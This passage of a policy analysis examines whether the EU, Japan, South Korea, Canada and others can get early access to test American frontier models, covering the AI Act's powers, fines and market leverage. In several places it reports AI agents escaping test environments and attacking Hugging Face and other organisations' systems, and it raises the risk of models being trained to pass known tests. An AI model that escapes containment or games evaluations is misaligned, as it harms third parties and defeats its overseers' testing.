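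On either reading, the three governments had little to bargain with. None of the accounts mentions a penalty for Anthropic if it left them out, or anything it received for including them. The company wanted a wider programme, and the three countries benefited when the US government stopped opposing it.

### What the June shutdown interrupted

South Korea had been a member for about ten days when the US export order of 12 June cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models. The South Korean broadcaster SBS reported in *미토스 수출통제에 한국 '글래스윙' 참여 제동…정부 "파악 중"* that KISA and the companies had permission to use Mythos but had not yet put it to real use. A ministry official said the government was calmly checking the facts and discussing its response in a group led by the presidential national security office.

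The order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, while Glasswing had begun with the older Mythos Preview. The South Korean reports mostly write "Mythos" for both, so it isn't certain which model KISA lost, or whether Anthropic could legally have kept providing the older one. 박 and 차 report in *앤트로픽 “중단된 미토스 모델, 수일 내 재개될 것”…정부, ‘AI 안전 동맹’ 총력전* that access stopped in practice. They also cite a Washington Post report that the organisations with early access included a South Korean telecoms company with alleged links to China. Their article doesn't name the company or give the evidence, but the allegation made some people in Seoul doubt that the country would keep its place in the programme.

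The published accounts contain much less about Japan and Canada. Users in both countries also had to stop using Mythos 5. The Treasury's help did not visibly protect Japan. Bessent was one of the officials who telephoned Amodei the day before the order to persuade him to withdraw the model, according to a Politico report cited in 경향신문's *‘미토스 수출통제’ AI 장벽 세운 미국…사이버보안 공동 대응 막힌 한국*. A month earlier, Bessent had promised Katayama access to the model's predecessor.

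Anthropic tried to reassure its new partners. Chris Ciauri, who runs its international business, said in Seoul on 17 June that he expected the controls to end within days. The company signed its memorandum with the science ministry the next morning, while the models were still offline. The controls lasted almost two more weeks, and the partial relaxation of 26 June did not help foreign governments.

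Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls had ended, and thanked users in general without listing countries, according to *앤트로픽 "美 정부, 미토스 수출통제 철회⋯내일부터 재개"* (안, 2026). KISA, the Canadian cyber centre and the Japanese government presumably regained access then, though none is reported to have confirmed it. If the order covered the model KISA was using, the agency was shut out for about two-thirds of its first month in the programme.

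The restored access did not extend to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic kept within the United States at its launch in September.

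## Does the EU AI Act give Brussels a right to test American models?

The European Union is the only one of the five that can order a developer to give government testers access to a model and fine it for refusing. The AI Act gives this power to the European Commission, which exercises it through its AI Office. The Commission can use the power once a model is on the European market, but the Act gives it no clear right to test a model before then. The EU therefore has no legal equivalent of the early access that UK AISI gets by agreement.

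### Which models the Act covers

The Act places its duties on a model's provider. SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, an annotated copy of the law, defines a provider as anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name. A Californian company that sells a model in Germany is therefore a provider. Under the definitions in SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, supplying a model for use in the EU as part of a commercial activity counts as making it available on the market, even if it is free.

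All providers of general-purpose models have basic duties, such as writing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Providers have extra duties if their model carries "systemic risk", meaning that the dangers of its most advanced abilities could have a significant effect across the EU. They must test the model (including by deliberately attacking it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. The extra duties also apply to openly released models, according to a summary by the Arabic-language news site Arab48.

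The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on sale. Mythos Preview and the other models in dispute in 2026 came too late to qualify for it. The European Commission couldn't enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

Providers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, even if the model isn't finished, according to the Commission's help site for the Act. The Commission may therefore learn of a model months before its release, but the notice doesn't entitle it to test the model.

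### From a request for documents to a fine

Four articles of the Act contain the powers that matter here.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, or its scientific panel needs them |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself and request access to it | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level |
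| 93 | Request changes, or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

Requests for information under the AI Act's *Article 91* are compulsory, and a provider "shall supply" the information by the deadline. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or failing to provide access to a model. This fine is *M*, the penalty for refusing, in the earlier sum. The limit of 3 per cent of turnover applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* mentions fines of up to 7 per cent for breaches of the Act, but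 that limit doesn't apply to providers of general-purpose models.

Article 92 comes closest to a right to test. The AI Office must first consult the Board, a group of representatives of the member states. The Commission can then request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" (European Commission, *Article 92*). It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

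The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how far this access can go. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It can ask for everything that the developer's own employees get. The developer must remove any constraint that would seriously hinder the evaluation, which presumably includes safety filters and tight limits on queries. It may also have to switch off logs of what the Commission's testers do, because it could use them to learn the testers' questions and train its next model to pass.

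On paper this amounts to full white-box access, but the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer could object to handing over the weights if API access would be enough. The regulation also requires the Commission to consider whether an outside expert has had contracts with the developer or another provider in the past 12 months. This may narrow the choice of experts, because many of the people who know these models best work for evaluators that developers hire.

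The AI Office might finish testing a model after its developer has already replaced it. Suppose the office requests documents on the day a model goes on sale and gives the company four weeks to answer. The office then takes two weeks to read the answer and consult the Board, and the developer gets two more weeks to set up access. If testing lasts the 20 business days in the code of practice, the office finishes 12 weeks after the launch. All of these periods except the 20 days are hypothetical. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in only about ten weeks.

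A warning from the scientific panel, 60 outside experts who advise the AI Office, could allow the office to investigate a systemic risk without first showing that the company's documents were insufficient.

If an evaluation raises a serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce that risk under Article 93 of the AI Act. The provider can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding. In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening the proceedings that lead to a fine. The Commission can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence appears, at first sight, to show a breach of the Act.

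Fining a company is slower because the Commission must first send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

According to the Commission's help site, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and use its formal powers only if those are not enough.

### What the Code of Practice promises

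In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose models, written by independent experts. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the Act.

Under the code's chapter on safety and security, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their most capable models. A developer can skip the outside testing if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looks for suitable evaluators early and can't find any. The developer chooses the evaluators, who can come from a private firm or a non-profit. A signatory can therefore keep its commitment without showing an unreleased model to any government.

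The code also leaves developers a good deal of freedom in how they test and report. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI measured the model's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks it refused. If a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 50 and refuses 20, it scores 50 by OpenAI's method, but 30 if refusals count as failures. Martino Lena considers OpenAI's choice defensible, and it is the more cautious of the two. But an official comparing reports from companies that used different methods would need to know about the difference. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of such judgement calls and have every provider state how it made them.

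### A public model, a restricted one and one that escapes

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. According to the preamble, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), the exclusion covers models used for the "sole purpose" of such activities, and the provider must comply with the Act once it places the model on the market.

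In a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, Zhang Ying argues that lawmakers wrote the Act with a finished product in mind, which leaves a structural gap because some of the most dangerous behaviour occurs while a company is still testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has replied to such doubts that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. She has a point, since a company that must assess a model's risks for its release has to start beforehand. But that duty doesn't give the AI Office a right to see the model before it is released.

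The law is clearest for a model that anyone in Europe can buy, as Claude Fable 5 was once it returned in July. From August, the Commission could request documents about it, order access and, if necessary, have Anthropic withdraw it. The law's weakness is that customers have the model before the Commission's right to test it becomes clear.

It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that only selected firms receive. Suppose an American developer gives a hacking model to 20 European banks and power companies so that they can repair their systems. The developer could argue that this is a trial and that the model is still in development. The Commission could answer that the firms are using the model in the EU, that the Act also covers models supplied for free, and that a bank fixing its own software isn't doing research for the developer. The Commission probably has the better argument,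 since the exclusion covers only models whose sole purpose is research and development. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

If the Commission is right, a developer that shares a model with a few European defenders is subject to all of the AI Office's testing powers under Article 92, but one that leaves Europe out altogether is not. For example, the Commission would have struggled to argue that Mythos 5.1 was on the EU market at its launch. A developer that wants to avoid the AI Office's testers can release a model elsewhere first, though it would lose European sales.

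In the summer of 2026, unreleased models reached outside systems by themselves. In mid-July, an agent based on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* describes both incidents.

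Some lawyers say the Act doesn't apply to models still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official told the press that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but in the official's view the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

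The wording of the law favours the lawyers, because the test is whether a company has supplied the model for use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, and a break-in that nobody at the company intended is hard to describe as supply. If the model was still only a research project, it also falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model, and Articles 91 to 93 apply only to general-purpose models and their providers.

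The law's purpose favours the Commission. The research exclusion makes sense for work that stays in the laboratory, where it can't harm the public. A model that attacks other people's computers affects public security in the way the Act's definition of systemic risk describes. It would be odd to exempt such a model while regulating chatbots that might help a hacker.

Even on the Commission's reading, it is unclear what the Commission could punish. If the Act begins to apply when the model escapes, it did not yet apply when the company failed to contain the model. The Commission might be able to demand a report on the incident but unable to fine the company for weak security during the test.

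The Commission can avoid part of this problem because OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the European market. The companies must assess the risks of those models and protect them against attack, and the Commission can ask for any information it needs to check that they do. That could include information about how a company isolates its test environments. The Commission would not necessarily get access to the unreleased model, though.

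### How the Commission tried to get Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the Commission's enforcement powers were almost four months from taking effect. The Commission could ask for access to the model, but it could not threaten a penalty if Anthropic refused.

The AI Office held several discussions with the company over the next weeks but got no access. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed this to a committee of the European Parliament on 6 May, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Around the same time, Anthropic was invited to discuss Mythos with members of the parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but declined, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

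OpenAI took advantage of its rival's absence. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the company's talks with the Commission, wrote in the week of 11 May to offer access to a new model that could find weaknesses in software. OpenAI had also begun to contact member states. Osborne said the access was meant to ensure that Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure were "properly defended". LaCasse's article describes an offer and continuing talks, although its headline says that OpenAI had granted access.

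OpenAI's offer shows that a government can benefit from competition between developers without passing a law. OpenAI could win goodwill in Brussels, and perhaps customers, while Anthropic looked uncooperative. But the Commission could learn very little from OpenAI's model about what Mythos could do.

Meanwhile, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission would make sure to get access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office could enforce the Act in August. Sioli said that Anthropic would then be under her office's jurisdiction if it wanted to operate in the EU. Regnier assumed that the Act would cover Mythos Preview, but Anthropic could have contested this because it offered the model only to selected organisations.

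Other European officials were less worried about being left out. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the same committee that companies were already repairing their systems successfully with less sophisticated models. Despina Spanou, a senior official in the Commission's digital department, said the discussion was about a whole class of new models and Europe also had to do the basics of cybersecurity.

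The Commission sent officials to San Francisco, where they were due to meet Anthropic on 28 May to learn more about Mythos and ask for access to it, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. Quartz reported that European governments and finance ministries had become impatient by then.

Throughout its negotiations with the Commission, Anthropic maintained that it needed clearance from Washington before it could give any foreign government access, according to a CNBC report that Quartz cites. The obstacle was probably real, since Washington had opposed a wider Glasswing programme that spring, though a company might also find it a convenient excuse. The AI Act gives the Commission no power over the US government.

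Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos at about the start of June, at the same time as the expansion of Project Glasswing. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* records the offer. The AI Office, which would do the testing, is not reported to have received such an offer.

The US export order interrupted foreign access in June, but ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September. The EU had waited about five months since the announcement of Mythos Preview, which UK AISI had tested in April without a law giving it the right to do so.

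ENISA got access after the Commission's powers took effect, so the prospect of enforcement may have helped. But Anthropic had offered it two months before that date, and in the same week it offered the model to Japan, South Korea and Canada, which have no comparable law. The main change between early May and early June seems to have been in Washington.

### The first formal requests

The Commission first used its new powers within a month of getting them, when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, but Mondaq gives 29 August.

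Virkkunen's statements support the earlier date. She told Euractiv that the Commission had used the powers "this week", and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* appeared on 26 August. The later date, 29 August, is probably the day she posted about the requests on LinkedIn, since it was a Saturday and Boursorama reports that she posted that weekend. Mätzler was also well placed to know, because his firm represents AI providers in their dealings with the EU.

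There was also confusion over whether companies had to answer. Mätzler writes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". In EU practice, companies can often ignore a simple request, but if they reply, their answers must not be false. According to Mondaq, the AI Act provides for simple requests for certain AI systems, meaning finished products that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot built by the same company as the model inside it.

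The August requests were binding, whatever the title suggested, because they went to companies as providers of models, and Article 91 has no such optional category. The wording may have misled some companies, because under Article 91 a request only has to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The fine for not answering is in Article 101.

In one set of requests, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety and security. In the other, it asked companies how they complied with European copyright law. According to Mondaq, the copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. An AFP report carried by Boursorama gives more than 30 as the total for both sets, so it is unclear how many companies received the safety questions.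 The Commission didn't publish the names, but Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the safety questions covered three topics: the use of external evaluators, the monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission was thus checking whether developers kept their promises under the code of practice by asking them to describe their tests, and was not yet running its own.

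Some of the questions concerned the summer's incidents. On 31 July a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the attacks before they became public, and that it would see whether it needed to follow up more formally. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report, the AI Office had received documents from the companies voluntarily, judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Her outlet had not independently verified the report.

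On the day of that report, Virkkunen said in a speech in Dublin that the AI Office had started to enforce the rules and had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. She didn't name the companies. Punto Informatico, however, reports that she confirmed an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. It is also unclear whether the two companies received separate requests about the incidents or only the August requests, described differently, since the subjects are nearly the same.

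Calling this an "investigation" may overstate what has happened. A request for information can come before formal proceedings, and the Commission has announced none against either company. By 11 October it was still reviewing replies from the companies it had written to.

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic could decide for themselves which documents to hand over. After a formal request, they could still argue that the Act didn't cover an unreleased model, but they would risk a fine if they stopped answering.

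### Has the Commission tested a model under Article 92?

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an evaluation under Article 92. Mondaq's review of the first requests lists evaluations among the steps companies should expect in future. The AI Office may have begun one confidentially, but it had little reason to hide its first use of a power it had been publicizing since the spring.

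The law's order of steps explains part of the delay. In October, the AI Office was still reading the replies to its August requests. A formal alert from the scientific panel could have been faster. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page lists a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, but it doesn't mention a formal alert.

The Commission also needs somewhere to run the tests. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September it was building its own secure environments for examining the most advanced models, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission would not say which versions of the models it hoped to test. Security matters more after the summer's incidents, since the AI Office would be embarrassed if a model escaped from its own laboratory. A secure environment would also make it harder for a developer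 to refuse access by arguing that the Commission might leak the model.

Staffing is another constraint on the AI Office. Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The two figures may not cover the same jobs, but the gap is large. Officials inside the office called it understaffed in an April Politico report cited by LaCasse. Mätzler notes that the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

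An unused power can still influence companies if they believe the Commission would use it. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission information before it could compel them. But developers will find the threat of an evaluation more convincing once the AI Office has completed one. The first attempt would also bring the unsettled legal questions to court. Until then, nobody will know whether the Commission could obtain the weights of an American model, particularly if Washington required an export licence for them.

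### Hungary's proposal

Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the frontier developers. This would address the weakness Article 92 leaves, because a team already on site could see a model while the company is still training it. The team could also have watched how the test environments worked before an agent escaped from them.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request access to a particular model for a particular evaluation, but the Act doesn't seem to allow the Commission a permanent office at the company. The regulation's phrase about the access of employees describes how deep the Commission's access can go in an evaluation. To set up a permanent office, the EU would have to change the law or persuade developers to agree.

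Agreement is possible. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Martino Lena points out that this came only days after Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. The commitment was to third-party evaluators, who may not include officials from a foreign government.

A European team would be most useful in an American developer's main laboratory, most likely in California, where the American rules on deemed exports apply. The EU could make placing a team there a condition of selling models in Europe, but its inspectors might still need permission from the US Commerce Department to work there.

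## Does a large market make developers comply?

A government can set conditions for selling in its own country even if it can't give orders to a laboratory in California. The EU has used such conditions to change how foreign companies behave in fields from food safety to privacy, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) named in *The Brussels Effect*. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules in Europe. If separate versions of its product would cost too much, it follows those rules everywhere else too, without the EU having to persuade any other government.

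So far, the pressure created by companies wanting to sell in the EU has worked much better on products already on sale than on testing before release. For it to work on testing, developers would have to show the EU their unreleased models because they wanted to sell there afterwards.

### Bradford's five conditions

In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) set out five conditions that must all hold. The market has to be so large that companies can't afford to avoid it. The government needs regulators who can enforce its rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. The rules must apply to something that can't move away, such as consumers, unlike capital, which investors can take elsewhere. The product also has to be "non-divisible", meaning the company would rather sell one version worldwide than a different one in each market.

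The table applies Bradford's conditions to two things the EU might want from a developer. The ratings are inferences, since she was not writing about AI testing.

| Condition | Selling a chatbot in the EU | Showing the EU an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Holds | Holds, if the developer plans to sell the model there |
| Capacity to regulate | Mostly holds | Weak, because the AI Office has few testers |
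| Strict rules | Holds | Fails, because the AI Act gives no clear right to test before release |
| Target that can't move | Holds, because the customers live in Europe | Fails, because the model can stay in America |
| Product costly to split | Disputed | Fails, because a developer can show a model to one government and not another |

ChatGPT is an example of how the conditions work for a product on sale. On 31 August 2026 it became the first AI chatbot to fall under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). OpenAI now has to assess and reduce the risks from illegal content, by January 2027 according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). It can't move its European users to a country with looser rules, so it has to comply or lose them.

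No government has both skilled testers and strong legal powers. UK AISI has skilled testers but no law to back it, while the EU has the AI Act but few testers. Enforcing the Act against frontier developers is also politically fragile, according to the researcher Anton Leicht, whose critique Schwab and colleagues summarise. He argues that European technology rules used to spread abroad because few people paid attention to them, and that this is no longer true of AI.

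Divisibility is the most disputed condition. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI rules are easier to split by market than privacy rules were. To comply with the EU's data-protection law, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for everyone else. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra risk assessments only for Europe. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself. Customising a model for each market would be expensive, so the code could become the worldwide standard for the companies that signed it.

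Even if the second argument is right, it doesn't give European testers access to a model. A developer can show a model to the US centre and not to the AI Office without making a second version. The benefits of testing are harder to confine to one market. If European testers found a flaw and the developer retrained the model to remove it, customers in Texas would get the safer model too. The Brussels effect could therefore spread the benefits of a European test around the world, but only if European testers were first allowed to run it.

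Developers can also easily vary release dates and locations by country. In 2026 OpenAI limited one preview to the United States, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only there. The main exception that year worked in the US government's favour. The June export order cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans. This fits what Bradford calls technical non-divisibility, and it gave the American rule worldwide effect.

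### What is each market worth?

American customers appear to matter far more to Anthropic's revenue than to its user numbers. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of the company's 2025 revenue of almost $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). That leaves roughly $1.6 billion for the rest of the world. But nearly 80 per cent of consumer use came from outside the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025).

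The two figures measure different things. Subscriptions brought in only $789 million in 2025, while customers who paid by usage brought in about $3.8 billion. Many of those customers are businesses that run Claude inside their own software, so their use wouldn't show up in a count of visits to the Claude website.

The middle column below shows Anthropic's figures for each country's share of Claude.ai use, with those for the smaller countries as reported in *Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026). The last column is a rough estimate that divides the 35 per cent or so of revenue from abroad among countries in proportion to their use.

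| Country | Share of Claude.ai use, 2025 | Estimated share of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21.6% | Nearly two-thirds (reported) |
| Japan | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| South Korea | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| United Kingdom | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| Canada | 2.1–2.6% | 0.9–1.2% |
| Germany and France | 2.1–2.6% each | 0.9–1.2% each |

The estimate puts Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together at only about 6 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. It probably understates the share from rich countries, because a bank in Tokyo is likely to spend more than the average foreign user. According to Reuters, two unnamed customers each supplied 12 per cent of the company's revenue in 2025. Even if the four countries spent twice the foreign average, together they would bring in only about as much as one of those customers.

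The EU's share is less clear because there is no published total for the bloc. Germany and France alone account for between 4.2 and 5.2 per cent of use, and there are 25 other members. The ranking also changes, and in a January report Anthropic (2026) placed Britain ahead of South Korea.

The best measure of OpenAI's European market is its number of users. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to 30 September 2026. That is about two in five EU residents, and more than four times the 45 million threshold for the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. Many of these users may pay nothing, so the figure can't be converted into revenue. OpenAI publishes it because the Act requires it to, and the Act doesn't apply in Britain, Japan, South Korea or Canada.

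Markets outside the United States could become more important to developers. Anthropic planned in 2025 to triple its international workforce, and it has subsidiaries in Britain, the EU, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). A regulator can also question a local subsidiary's staff and seize its assets.

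### A fine compared with a lost market

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and makes 15 per cent of its sales in the EU. That share may be too high for Anthropic, since it would be over two-fifths of the company's foreign revenue. The AI Act would cap the developer's fine at 3 per cent of turnover, or €600 million, while leaving the EU would cost it €3 billion in sales a year.

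The company might also delay its launch in the EU. Suppose a new model raises sales by a fifth wherever it is available, while customers elsewhere keep paying for the old one. EU sales are €250 million a month, so a one-month delay would cost the company €50 million in extra sales.

| Event | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Maximum fine, once | €600 million |
| A year without any EU sales | €3 billion |
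| New model launches a month late in the EU | €50 million |
| New model launches a month late worldwide | About €333 million |

A company that had to choose between paying the maximum fine once and leaving the EU would pay the fine. The €3 billion overstates the loss from leaving, though, because the company would also stop paying to serve those customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. At that rate, the loss would be about €2 billion.

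The loss from leaving the EU could be smaller still. Anthropic said in its filing that customers wanted more than its available computing power could supply, so it could use the computers that had served Europe to serve customers waiting elsewhere. If it recovered half the loss this way, leaving would cost it about €1 billion a year. A large market therefore gives a government less leverage while the company can't meet demand elsewhere.

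The delays matter most for testing. The 20 business days in the EU's code of practice are about a month. If the AI Office wanted to test a model before it went on sale anywhere, the developer might have to postpone the whole launch, at a cost of €333 million. Delaying only the European launch by a month would cost €50 million. The developer would accept the worldwide delay only if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above 55 per cent, but it would accept the European delay if it thought the chance was a little over 8 per cent.

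The EU could therefore probably win a month of testing before European customers got the model. The testing would protect those customers from a faulty product, but the developer could still release the model elsewhere first, and criminals there could use it to harm Europeans, for example by attacking a hospital.

### Why does the threat have to be credible?

In the earlier bargaining calculation, a 20 per cent chance of a €600 million fine is an expected loss of €120 million, while a 1 per cent chance of losing €3 billion of sales is an expected loss of only €30 million. The smaller penalty is therefore the stronger threat if officials are much more likely to impose it.

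A company could doubt that it will have to pay a fine, because the Commission may not be able to prove a breach, a court may cancel the fine, or European leaders may drop the case in response to American trade retaliation.

The legal limit on fines can also be low relative to a fast-growing company's current revenue, because the AI Act bases it on turnover from the previous financial year. For a fine imposed on Anthropic in 2026, the limit would be 3 per cent of its 2025 revenue, or about $138 million. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives the company's revenue for April to June 2026 as $11.6 billion, so the maximum fine would be slightly more than its average daily revenue in that quarter.

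The limit on Anthropic's fine will rise in 2027, when it will be based on 2026 revenue. The company had taken in $33 billion by the end of September, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), so the limit will be at least about $1 billion. The Commission will be able to threaten a much larger fine without any change to the law, but it will still have to convince companies that it would impose it.

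### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy provides the best example of a European government quickly changing an AI company's behaviour. On 30 March 2023 the Italian data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, told people too little about how it used that data, and had no system for keeping out young children. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

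On 11 April the authority listed the changes it wanted by the end of the month. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had published a fuller explanation of how it used personal data and asked Italian users to confirm their age. OpenAI had also given people across Europe a form to object to the use of their data in training, so one country's order had changed the service for the whole region.

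The threat was believable because the authority had already carried it out. Other European privacy regulators had set up a task force on ChatGPT, and OpenAI risked losing many more users if they followed Italy. The changes were easy to make because OpenAI needed only new text, an age check and a form, and didn't have to show anyone a secret model. The US government is not known to have objected.

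A request for early access has few of these advantages. The developer hasn't put the model on sale, so a regulator could block only its older products. That would punish the company over a different model, and a court might find it disproportionate.

Italy acted just as quickly against the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, with less effect. The authorities banned its app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the model's weights, as CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) points out. An American developer that keeps its weights private is more exposed to such a ban, because its customers need its servers. But a country that blocks a closed American model may push some of its users towards an open Chinese one, which the country's testers can't control either.

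### Launches that came late

Technology companies have often responded to European rules by delaying launches in the EU. Google opened its chatbot Bard to more than 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU. Ireland's privacy regulator held up a launch planned for June because Google had given it too little information. Google launched Bard in the EU in July, after changing the information and controls it offered users.

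In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back several AI features from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. The features reached European iPhones the following spring. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal Llama model, which could handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment.

A company that holds back a product may find the rules hard to follow, or it may want European customers to complain to their politicians. An outsider usually can't tell which. Bard is the regulator's clearest success, because Google made changes to enter the market. Meta's decision shows that a company can also withhold a particular model from Europe, at least for a time, and keep its other business there.

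About nine in ten model releases reached the EU on time, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's figures cited earlier. Most developers evidently think Europe is worth the trouble of complying with its current rules. But none of those rules clearly requires developers to hand over a model before its release, so the figure can't show how they would react to one that did.

### When exclusion hurts the country that threatens it

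A government that bars a developer from its market also takes the model away from its own banks, hospitals and ministries. European politicians were furious when the US order cut off such organisations in June. If the Commission withdrew a model over a test, the same organisations would lose it and have reason to blame the Commission.

Excluding a developer from a market can harm customers more than it harms the developer. Suppose European customers pay €3 billion a year for a company's models and get €9 billion of value from them. If the EU excludes the company, the company loses at most €3 billion a year in sales, but its customers lose €6 billion, the value they received beyond what they paid. The developer can do this calculation too, so it will suspect that the EU is bluffing when it threatens exclusion.

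Competition makes the threat more believable. If those customers could switch to a rival at the same price and get €8 billion of value, they would lose only €1 billion, and the excluded company would see a competitor take its business. A government therefore has the most leverage when one developer refuses to let it test and the others agree. An American objection to foreign testing can remove this advantage by making all the developers refuse. The White House's reported request in September didn't cover every developer, since it didn't involve Google.

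Switching is also harder than the example suggests. A bank may have written its software around one model, trained its staff on it and had auditors approve the result. Hindustan Times reported that nearly 12,000 organisations were spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic when it filed for its share sale, up from fewer than 1,000 the year before. The report has no separate figures for Europe or Asia, but customers there would probably ask their governments not to cut them off.

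Models that find security flaws make the problem worse, because a country without them may be easier to attack. Japan's finance minister could hardly have threatened to ban Anthropic while asking for Mythos to protect Japanese banks. The EU was in a similar position that spring, when ENISA spent weeks asking for access. CEPS describes the EU as "queuing" for technology it ought to be shaping.

Governments can make smaller threats that hurt their own citizens less. A ministry could buy only models that its national institute had tested, which would not affect private customers. The Commission could restrict one new model and let the developer keep selling its older ones. In the example above, that would cost the developer €50 million a month, or €600 million over a year, which equals the maximum fine. European customers would go without the improvements, but their existing software would keep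 working.

Such a restriction is easiest to impose before customers depend on the new model, but many may already be using it by the time the AI Office finishes its tests.

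## How does Washington resist foreign rules on American AI companies?

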